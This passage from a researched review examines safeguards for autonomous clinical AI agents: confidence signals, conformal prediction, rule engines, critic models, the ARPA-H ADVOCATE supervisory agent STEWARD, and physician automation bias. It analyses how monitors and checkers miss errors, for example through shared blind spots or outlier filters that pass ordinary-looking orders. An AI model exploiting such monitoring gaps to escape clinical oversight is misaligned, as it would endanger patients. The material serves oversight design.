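Some of the diagnoses that passed the threshold and were counted as errors may have been correct. In one case, the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis (inflammation of small fatty pouches on the bowel), which matched the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for this condition, so the reference label was diverticulitis. In another, the agent diagnosed pancreatitis and the label was cholecystitis, but the full record listed both. In a blinded review of 181 cases, physicians judged the agent's diagnosis valid in 4.4% even though it differed from the label.

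Other errors were real. Physicians reviewed ten VivaBench cases in which the runs agreed closely on a diagnosis that the grader marked wrong. In one, a patient with high blood calcium had an overactive parathyroid gland, but the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a cancer that can also raise calcium. Myeloma was a plausible and familiar diagnosis, and the agent gave too little weight to the evidence against it.

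A model that makes the same mistake every time fails pass^k, but at the bedside there is no reference answer to reveal the mistake, so the agreement between its answers makes it look reliable. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the same weakness in older models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were overconfident when confidence was measured by the agreement between repeated answers.

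Zhang and colleagues also tried a critic, a second agent that the first could consult before submitting its diagnosis. The critic ran on MedGemma, a medical model, and looked for weaknesses and dangerous alternatives in the first agent's list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, so the researchers left it out of their main analyses.

### Judging the trajectory

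Repeating a case five times takes about five times as much computing, and a live patient can't give five independent histories. Two later studies therefore tried to estimate confidence from a single run.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, October 2026) describes Sentinel, a system for agents that answer questions by querying an intensive-care database. Sentinel consists of two small classifiers trained on transcripts of the agent's past attempts. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other whether the agent's answer will be correct. The system can refuse a question at the start, stop the agent midway or withhold its final answer.

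Sentinel's raw scores were too high. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, only 71% of answers with a raw score of at least 0.9 were correct. To calibrate the scores, Song and colleagues measured how often answers with each score were correct on a separate set of 2,160 questions, then replaced the raw scores with those frequencies. On new questions, 77.7% of answers with an adjusted score between 0.7 and 0.8 were correct. The expected calibration error fell from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

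Chow's rule sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of correct answers that one error cancels out. At λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, and Sentinel cut the share of questions GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55% while raising the accuracy of those answers from 54% to 69%. At λ = 9, the threshold is 90%, and only three of the 2,101 test questions produced an answer with higher adjusted confidence, so Sentinel withheld almost every answer. The 99% threshold corresponds to λ = 99.

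GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger agent would pass more often, but it may also be harder to monitor. The AUC for predicting correct answers was about 0.92 for two weak models, whose transcripts were full of error messages and hastily made-up content. It was 0.762 for GPT-4o, whose failures looked more like its successes. Sentinel also needs new training data for each agent.

### Judging the evidence

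*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to estimate whether an agent has collected enough evidence for a diagnosis. When the agent is ready to submit, software hides its diagnosis and reasoning and shows the same model only the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging. The model rates the sufficiency of this evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". Because the diagnosis and reasoning are hidden, a persuasive explanation cannot influence the rating. The software reads the probability of each level, subtracts the model's preference for that level when given blank input, and computes an average between 0 and 1.

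Qiu and colleagues tested this on the same 551 emergency cases with Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model that was right 84.0% of the time. Accuracy was 98.91% among the half of cases with the highest sufficiency scores from a single run. Selecting half the cases by agreement over five runs gave the same accuracy, while selecting them by token probability gave 89.82%. The extra sufficiency rating took less than 0.3% of the time of a full consultation.

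An agent can have sufficient evidence and still misread it. In another set of cases, a patient had gallstones and an ambiguous ultrasound. The agent diagnosed biliary colic, a passing pain from gallstones, in the first run, but correctly found an inflamed gallbladder in the other four. Because the evidence scored high, only repeating the run revealed the problem.

The researchers therefore proposed a procedure with three levels. A hospital first tests the single-run method on local cases with known diagnoses. If that isn't accurate enough, it tests agreement over five runs, provided that the history and test results are already on file. If that also fails, clinicians review every case. A method passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy is at least 95%.

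This requirement means that verifying a high target takes many cases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 95% target takes at least 52 accepted cases with no errors. By the same formula, a 99% target takes 268. When they raised the target to 98%, the procedure sent all patients to clinicians in 85.5% of simulated trials on the emergency cases. Each trial had 300 local cases and accepted about 150, and even 150 cases with no errors support a claim of only 98.2%.

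The procedure also rejected the agent where its performance was weak. On the half of the 274 VivaBench cases with the highest sufficiency scores, the agent was only 55.5% accurate with the small model and 86.1% accurate with the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among 181 patients with liver cancer, accuracy in the top half was 98.9% with complete records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and 84.6% without any imaging reports. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added more patients with a rarer type of liver cancer. In both situations, repeated runs often produced the same wrong diagnosis.

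When evidence is missing, the agent can sometimes ask for it instead of deferring. For example, it could ask the 68-year-old about the penicillin reaction and then continue. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 sets of incomplete evidence and let them choose whether to decide, ask or defer. The models disagreed on 137 of them. Compared with a choice between deciding and abstaining, the option to ask prevented some wrong decisions but also some correct ones. However, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely on exam questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

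### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses and wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

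1. For each past case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the model gives our patient a 68% probability of a simple kidney infection and 24% of an infection behind a kidney stone, the set contains both. The agent can then order a scan or defer to a clinician. If the set contains a single diagnosis, the agent may act.

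For a new patient from the same population, the set contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. With 99 past cases, that probability is also at most about 91%. This holds even for a bad model, but its sets are larger and less useful. Statisticians call this probability coverage, which is different from the share of cases an agent handles itself.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the sets may include the correct diagnosis less often for some groups, such as people with poor kidney function. It also doesn't apply separately to the cases on which the agent acts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a set of two diagnoses, which includes the correct one for 490 of them, and the other 500 get a single diagnosis, which is correct for 410. In total, 900 sets include the correct diagnosis, which meets the guarantee, but an agent that acts on the single diagnoses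 is right only 82% of the time.

The guarantee can also fail when the patients change. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) calibrated five simple classifiers for chronic kidney disease on patients from a hospital in India, aiming for prediction sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 80% to 98% of the time for other patients from that hospital, but only 21% to 25% of the time for 97 patients from Boston. This was a deliberately extreme test, and none of the classifiers was a language model. The disease was much rarer in the Boston group, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so the software filled them in with typical values from India. But the sets showed no sign of the failure, and for four of the five classifiers, most still contained one confident answer.

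With language models, the guarantee can fail even if the patients stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that eight small models met a 90% target on average when their settings matched those used for calibration, but the guarantee no longer held when a change in settings altered the scores. These settings include the amount of randomness and the numerical precision at which the model runs. A hospital's supplier might change the precision to save computing without considering the result a new model.

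## Software that checks the agent's decisions

Confidence signals come from the agent itself, so they can look reassuring even when it makes the same mistake in every run. Developers can add checks outside the agent. Fixed clinical rules can block a dangerous order, a second model can criticise the decision, and a supervisory agent can monitor the first agent while it treats patients.

Suppose the agent treating the 68-year-old never opened the discharge letter about the collapse after penicillin. It found an empty allergy list and didn't ask the patient. It then ordered co-amoxiclav tablets, which contain a penicillin. It also took no urine sample and arranged to send the patient home without ruling out sepsis.

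### Fixed clinical rules

A rule engine is ordinary software that checks an order against rules written by clinicians. It reads structured data such as the drug, the dose, the latest creatinine, current medicines and listed allergies. It can block a dose above a limit, a dangerous combination of drugs, or a drug contraindicated by one of the patient's conditions. The same input always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the rule that produced it.

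For our patient, the engine searches the allergy list for penicillin, finds nothing and allows the order. The dose is within the limit for the patient's kidneys, and no listed medicine interacts with it. Every rule worked correctly, but the patient's reaction to penicillin was recorded only in free text. If someone had entered it in the allergy list, the engine would have blocked the order every time.

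Rules can also check whether a step took place. A rule against giving penicillins before the patient has answered a question about allergies would have stopped this order, as would a rule against giving antibiotics before collecting a urine sample. The second rule needs an exception for septic patients who can't produce a sample quickly, and exceptions like this make rule sets grow.

An overly broad rule can also cause harm. Banning all cephalosporins after any penicillin reaction would prevent the few cross-reactions, but it would steer all other patients towards drugs with other serious risks. Most rules also run only when the agent places an order, so they can't catch orders it should have placed but didn't. Most of the severe errors reported in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions.

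### A second model as critic

A critic is a language model that looks for faults in the agent's proposed decision. It can read free text and flag problems that no rule covers. It can block an order only if the surrounding software makes the agent wait for its review.

The errors a critic can detect depend on the information it receives. If it receives only the agent's summary of our patient, which says "no known allergies", it has no basis for flagging co-amoxiclav, though it might flag the decision to send home a patient who could be septic. If it searches the record itself, it may find the discharge letter. A persuasive explanation from the agent can also mislead the critic, so Qiu and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning from the model that rated the evidence.

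The critic that Zhang and colleagues tested on emergency cases didn't improve accuracy, but other studies report clear gains from using several agents. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors must quickly choose between dissolving the clot, removing it through a catheter and giving standard medicines. Averaged over six models, the multi-agent system produced at least one hallucination in 20.6% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the model alone, and at least one omission in 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. Treatment accuracy rose from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 72.4% to 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

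However, the three "agents" in this system do not criticise one another. One summarises the case, one supplies four short reasoning steps based on guidelines, and one restricts the answer to four options. When the researchers compared versions with different parts, the reasoning steps added 6.3 percentage points to treatment accuracy, the fixed options 3.8 and the summary only 0.6. For classifying the cause of the stroke, the summary added 4.1 points and the fixed options subtracted 5.1. A developer could probably get much of the gain in treatment accuracy by giving a single model the same steps and options.

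The comparison may also make the system look better than it is. The models alone answered in free text, which an automated grader interpreted, whereas the full system picked one of the four options. The researchers excluded patients with incomplete information or competing urgent conditions, whom an autonomous agent would have to treat. Even the best version, with DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated in 10.9% of cases and omitted something in 14.7%. Yan and colleagues recommend it only as support for physicians. In their test, 12 physicians made correct treatment decisions 88.6% of the time with the system's advice and 73.1% without it.

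Extra agents seem to help when they add something the first one lacked. In the stroke study, this was a set of guideline steps and a limited choice of answers. Klang and colleagues gave each agent a smaller workload, and Ge and colleagues' system searched again for missing evidence. By contrast, neither Zhang and colleagues' critic nor Ge and colleagues' majority vote added new patient data, and neither helped much. These studies used different models and tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if models often make the same mistakes.

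### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A checker catches none of the errors it would also make itself, and 90% of the rest. The table shows how the checker's performance depends on the share of the agent's errors that it would also make.

| Share of the agent's errors that the checker would also make | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share caught |
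|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 20% | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| 40% | 27 | 23 | 54% |
| 60% | 18 | 32 | 36% |

Adding another checker with the same weaknesses hardly helps. With a 40% overlap, the first checker misses 20 shared errors and 3 others. A second one would probably catch most of those 3, but no number of such checkers would catch the 20.

An agent and its checker can make the same mistakes because they had similar training, use the same outdated guideline or start from the same wrong fact about the patient. If the first agent's summary omits a penicillin reaction, a critic that relies on that summary will miss it too, even if it uses another company's model. Developers can reduce these shared errors by giving the checker the original record, letting it run its own search and, where possible, using a different kind of method. Rules and language models fail for different reasons,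 so they complement each other better than two similar models do.

Researchers can test a checker by planting random mistakes, such as a tenfold dose, in correct orders, but this only measures how well it catches mistakes of that kind. To find out how well it would protect patients, they have to collect the agent's own errors and count how many the checker catches.

### A supervisory agent during use

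The main attempt to build a supervisory agent for medicine is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). In September 2026, ARPA-H announced the teams for the programme, which will cost up to $62.7 million. The teams will build an autonomous agent for patients with heart failure, a supervisory agent to monitor it, and the means to test both in large health systems.

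Heart failure suits such an agent because its treatment requires many small adjustments. According to Hodson (2026), doctors start patients on four classes of drug and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. A wrong adjustment can injure the kidneys or disturb the heart's rhythm.

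ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes a software supervisor that receives both the patient's inputs and the clinical agent's outputs. The supervisor estimates how urgent the case is, how accurate and uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and how risky it would be to act or not to act. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning gets worse over time, the supervisor can stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode.

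For our patient, a supervisor like this could hold the co-amoxiclav because the agent never asked about allergies. If the patient's blood pressure fell an hour later, the supervisor could cancel the discharge and call a doctor, whereas a rule or critic that ran only when the order arrived would miss the change. Over a month, the supervisor could also detect that the agent had started sending more patients home, which no check of a single order can reveal. But it can't detect a reaction that nobody recorded and the patient doesn't mention. If it receives only the parts of the record that the agent retrieved, it will also miss the discharge letter.

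### Keeping clinical authority in rules

Two of the three teams building the patient-facing agent do not give the language model authority over clinical decisions. At Atman Health, the model reads records and talks to patients, while a rule engine makes the clinical decisions. Hodson reports that the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of a drug with a reason for giving it, and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks whether anything rules it out, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

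UpDoc has clinicians build a rule system that compares every proposed action with approved protocols before the software carries it out, according to ARPA-H. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared UpDoc software that guides insulin doses within what HLTH (2026) describes as tightly specified boundaries. The third team, Tempus AI, is extending its patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes.

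Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, argues that a language model should not act alone on reasoning that nobody can examine. Patel sells a rule-based system, but his argument is sound for the decision itself. A cardiologist can read a rule about potassium and dispute it before it harms a patient, but cannot do the same with a model's internal numbers.

The argument is weaker for the facts the engine applies its rules to. If a patient mentions on the phone that their shoes feel tight and the model doesn't record possible swelling, the engine will apply the right rules to an incomplete description. The model might record the swelling in one call and not in the next, so the system can be inconsistent even though the engine isn't.

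Rules also take a lot of work to maintain. To review each of Atman's 9,000 criteria once a year, clinicians would have to check about 36 every working day. That may be feasible for heart failure, where a few drug classes and measurable targets cover much of the treatment. It would be much harder for an emergency department, where a fever can have hundreds of causes and guidelines differ on which antibiotic to give first. Models can handle that variety, but their failures are harder to predict and explain than those of rules.

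For a high-stakes order, it makes sense to let either the fixed safety rules or the checking model stop the agent, but not to let the model overrule the rules. A model that finds the discharge letter could then block co-amoxiclav after the rules had passed it. If the rules had blocked the drug, only a clinician could release it. This arrangement catches more errors than either check alone but also raises more false alarms.

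### Stanford's three-stage supervisor

Stanford University leads the only team that ARPA-H selected to build the supervisor. The team's system, STEWARD, has $14.9 million in funding, according to *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026). STEWARD starts with checks that need little computing and uses more at each stage.

1. An outlier filter compares the patient's information and the agent's recommendation with data from clinical trials. Where no such data exist, it uses past decisions and guidelines.
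2. A rule-based screen checks the information behind the recommendation, including medical history, doses and drug interactions.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth, evaluates the clinical agent's reasoning and gives a rationale for each claim that a person can inspect.

The first stage could be a weak point if only suspicious cases move on to the next. Co-amoxiclav is an ordinary choice for a kidney infection, so the order for our patient might not count as an outlier. The auditing agent would then never look for the letter.

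Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that a patient can have several right treatments, so the team focuses on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. This avoids penalising an agent for choosing one acceptable antibiotic over another. Akshay Chaudhari, another leader, suggested that a critic usually has an easier job than an artist. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, disagrees. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, he calls the supervisor the more difficult piece. Recognising one wrong order may well be easier than planning a whole treatment, but ARPA-H wants a supervisor that can recognise wrong orders for any disease and from any clinical agent, usually within a second.

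ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train the supervisor independently of the clinical agent, partly to reduce the tendency of one AI system to agree with another. But it excludes proposals to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) from scratch, so every team has to start from an existing one. Vuong and Pennic (2026) report in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that OpenAI is a partner of both Stanford's team and UpDoc's. The two teams' systems won't necessarily use the same model, but evaluators should find out whether they do and measure how often both fail on the same cases.

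### What the systems have to achieve

The call for proposals sets targets for the first 12 months (Phase 1A) and the next 12 (Phase 1B). The table lists the main ones.

| Target | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical agent** | | |
| Diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning no worse than cardiologists' | On synthetic data | With simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions | >85% | >95% |
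| Appropriate triage | >85% | >95% |
| Serious errors | <5% | <3% |
| Errors that the system corrects itself | >85% | >90% |
| Correct selection of relevant records | >93% | >95% |
| Adaptation to patients' preferences | >90% | >95% |
| **Supervisory agent** | | |
| Judging the clinical agent's accuracy | >85% | >95% |
| Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | >85% | >95% |
| Quantifying the hallucination rate | >85% | >95% |
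| Determining the uncertainty of clinical inferences | >85% | >95% |
| Determining urgency and the risk of intervening | >90% | >97% |
| Judging whether tasks go to the right staff | >90% | >97% |
| **Both** | | |
| Response time | <3 seconds | <1 second |

The 3% target for serious errors has no stated unit, so it could apply to decisions, conversations or patients. If it applies to decisions, and a patient's treatment takes 20 of them, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A supervisor that caught 95% of these errors would reduce that chance to about 3%. But if it shared a third of the agent's errors, missed all of those and caught 95% of the rest, the chance would be about 20%.

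The supervisor's main target is also ambiguous. If the agent is wrong in 3% of decisions, a supervisor that approves everything judges 97% of them correctly, which exceeds the 95% target without catching any errors. Evaluators therefore need to report both the share of errors the supervisor stops and the share of correct decisions it stops by mistake. At the same 3% error rate, a supervisor that stopped 95% of errors and approved 95% of correct decisions would send about 77 of every 1,000 decisions to a clinician, and fewer than 30 of those would contain an error.

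ARPA-H has pushed for more autonomy during the programme, amending its call to make a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals, according to Apadula's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* leaves the choice of formal safety methods to the teams. The supervisor is meant to end the need for clinicians to approve each output in advance, although Ashley described STEWARD to Vuong as an assistive tool for physicians. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety".

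### Independent tests and the route to the FDA

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. Its first study starts in month 9 and uses synthetic patients. In the second, which starts in month 21, people will interact with the agents, and evaluators will compare the results with those of cardiologists. ARPA-H also wants tests of unusual cases at the limits of what the agents can handle. After each study, ARPA-H can drop teams that perform poorly, but there is only one supervisor team, so it has no competitor to choose if STEWARD falls short.

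In the final 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Kaiser Permanente plans to deploy the agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Some will run in shadow mode, processing real cases without affecting care. Another group will test them in five health systems with large rural populations, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

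These trials can show whether patients do better with the whole system, but not how much the supervisor contributes, because they test the agent and the supervisor together. To measure that, researchers would also have to review a random sample of the decisions the supervisor let through and count the errors.

The clinical agent needs FDA authorisation as a medical device. UpDoc plans trials under an exemption that lets companies test unauthorised devices on patients. Atman intends to apply for the same exemption at month 12, after early discussions with the FDA, and to run a shadow-mode study at one centre before it seeks authorisation. The supervisor will instead go through the FDA's process for qualifying tools that evaluate other companies' devices.

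ARPA-H requires the first FDA application for the clinical agent within 24 months of the award, when the large randomised trials are only due to begin. The FDA will therefore receive it before anyone knows whether patients treated with the agent in those trials do better than patients given usual care.

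## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a doctor to decide what to do when the agent defers a doubtful case or a supervisory agent holds an order. In experiments, physicians miss many of the AI's errors, especially when its advice looks well supported. The deferral calculations assumed that the doctor catches every error.

### Four forms of review

The strictest form of review is approval before action, in which the agent prepares an order but a clinician must sign it before it takes effect. Approval can prevent any error that is evident from what the clinician sees, such as an order for co-amoxiclav when the patient's penicillin reaction is on the same screen. It works less well for omissions, because a doctor approving an antibiotic may not think about the urine sample the agent never ordered.

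Under live supervision, a clinician follows the agent's work and can stop it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent on the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This prevents harm from errors that are noticed in time, but 15 minutes is too long for a severe allergic reaction.

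Another option is for clinicians to review only the cases that the agent defers. They can then correct mistakes in those cases, but they never see the agent's confident mistakes, so they can't correct or count them.

In an audit, clinicians check a random sample of finished cases. This usually happens too late to help the patients in the sample, and it doesn't help patients outside it. But a random sample includes the agent's confident mistakes about as often as they occur, so clinicians can use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong overall. The hospital can then use that estimate to restrict or stop the agent before it harms later patients.

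### What each form leaves behind

Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer detects and corrects. The error rate after approval is *e*(1 − *d*). The table assumes 10,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong, and reviewers who detect 60% of the errors in the decisions they review. It also assumes that the agent defers 30% of its decisions and that the deferred decisions contain 80% of the errors.

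| Form of review | Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors detected | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Approval of every decision | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Review of deferred cases | 3,000 | 400 | 240 | 260 |
| Audit of a random 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 470 to 500 |

The audit finds 30 of the 500 errors, so between 470 and 500 remain, depending on how many can still be reversed. It is much more useful for estimating the error rate. Thirty errors in 1,000 decisions is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 4.3%. That is below the true 5% because auditors miss errors too. If the hospital knows that its auditors detect 60% of errors, it can divide by 0.6 to get an estimate of 5%, with an interval from about 3.5% to 7.1%. It can estimate the detection rate by slipping cases with known errors into the auditors' queue.

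Reviewers also overrule correct decisions, which does the same damage as false alarms from a software check. If they wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors, and approval leaves 390 errors instead of 200. With *f* as the rate of wrong changes, approval reduces the number of errors only if

*f* < *ed*/(1 − *e*)

In this example, the limit is 3.2%. It falls to 0.6% for an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time, so reviewers have to be more careful about overruling a more accurate agent.

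### How wrong advice affects physicians

Human review depends on people checking AI output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that they don't always do so. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this problem, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

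Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice, so the flawed advice probably had a larger effect in the other three.

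However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. A physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would also have missed that help.

A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Its 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figures from that of the colour-coded ratings.

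The planted errors were also fairly easy for the traffic light to flag, because the other three models wouldn't be expected to repeat an error that researchers had planted in one model's answer. Models often make the same mistakes on their own, and the light could well be green for those.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's natural errors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

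How they responded to CORA depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found them supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Chanda and colleagues didn't experimentally vary the quality of the citations, which would have settled this. Still, the result complicates the case for evidence grounding, because a passage about the right disease that doesn't prove the answer may make a wrong answer harder to reject than no passage at all. Vanderbilt University's *Factors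 influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can similarly raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations.

In 61 decisions, physicians started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one, compared with 17 in which they gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong.

### Committing to a diagnosis first

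If seeing the AI's answer biases physicians, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. In both groups, the software also summarised where physician and AI agreed and disagreed.

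The AI-first group scored 85% and the physician-first group 82%, up from 75% before its members saw the AI's analysis. The three-point difference could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. After seeing the AI's analysis, the physician-first group's scores on those decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps physicians to resist wrong advice.

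When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. The physicians pasted them into the model along with the case, and in 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A second opinion is much less useful if it repeats the first, so the software should have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

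*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. The paper's agent, PULSE, searches the medical literature, and its first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Five junior specialists averaged 35% on their own. After reviewing PULSE's output, each corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors and reached 48% to 56% accuracy. The output also led some of them to abandon correct diagnoses, though all five gained more correct diagnoses than they lost.

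These specialists caught very few of PULSE's errors. PULSE was wrong in 35 cases, and subtracting from the published results shows that each specialist's final diagnosis was right in at most 3 of them, a detection rate of at most 9%. If reviewers with that detection rate checked 10,000 decisions containing 500 errors, they would miss about 457 of the errors.

Another six physicians saw PULSE's output from the start. They were right in 3 to 14 of the 35 cases, but were wrong in 6 to 20 cases that PULSE had right. So committing to a diagnosis first did not make physicians more independent here, and may have made them less so. The evidence is weak because different people worked in each order and three of the six were residents. The diseases were also so rare that many of the physicians probably had no correct diagnosis of their own to keep.

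### Approving an agent's draft

In those studies, physicians made the diagnosis themselves with AI advice. Approving an agent's finished work is a different task, and the most detailed test of it used Google's guardrailed AMIE. AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat but may not offer a diagnosis or advice specific to the patient. A second agent checks every reply and rewrites any that breaks this rule. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

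Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took histories and wrote drafts under the same restrictions as AMIE. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison favours AMIE because none of these clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working. The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took them about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a complete consultation by text.

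Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. They also rated the reviewers' final decisions favourably in only half of the scenarios. But the reviewers consistently corrected details AMIE had invented, and often added important tests or arranged more urgent care. Many other edits only shortened AMIE's long notes, so a rating of diagnostic quality wouldn't show any benefit from them.

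The reviewers could not question the patient. AMIE had asked about only 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists. Both human groups asked about fewer, and even a good clinician wouldn't cover them all. A reviewer who notices that the transcript never mentions penicillin can ask for a follow-up, but one who doesn't notice has no other way to find out. Several reviewers said in interviews that the work took considerable effort, even though they had only a chat transcript and a one-page note to check.

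### Reading a long trajectory

At 30 seconds per step, reading the full trajectory of a 25-step case would take 12.5 minutes. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took about 11 minutes to diagnose a written case with the AI's help, so reviewing a full trajectory could take longer than diagnosing the case.

A serious error can also be spread over steps that look harmless separately. Suppose the agent finds the 68-year-old's allergy list empty in step 6 and orders co-amoxiclav in step 19. The agent mistakenly treated an empty list as proof of no allergy, but no line of the record states that decision.

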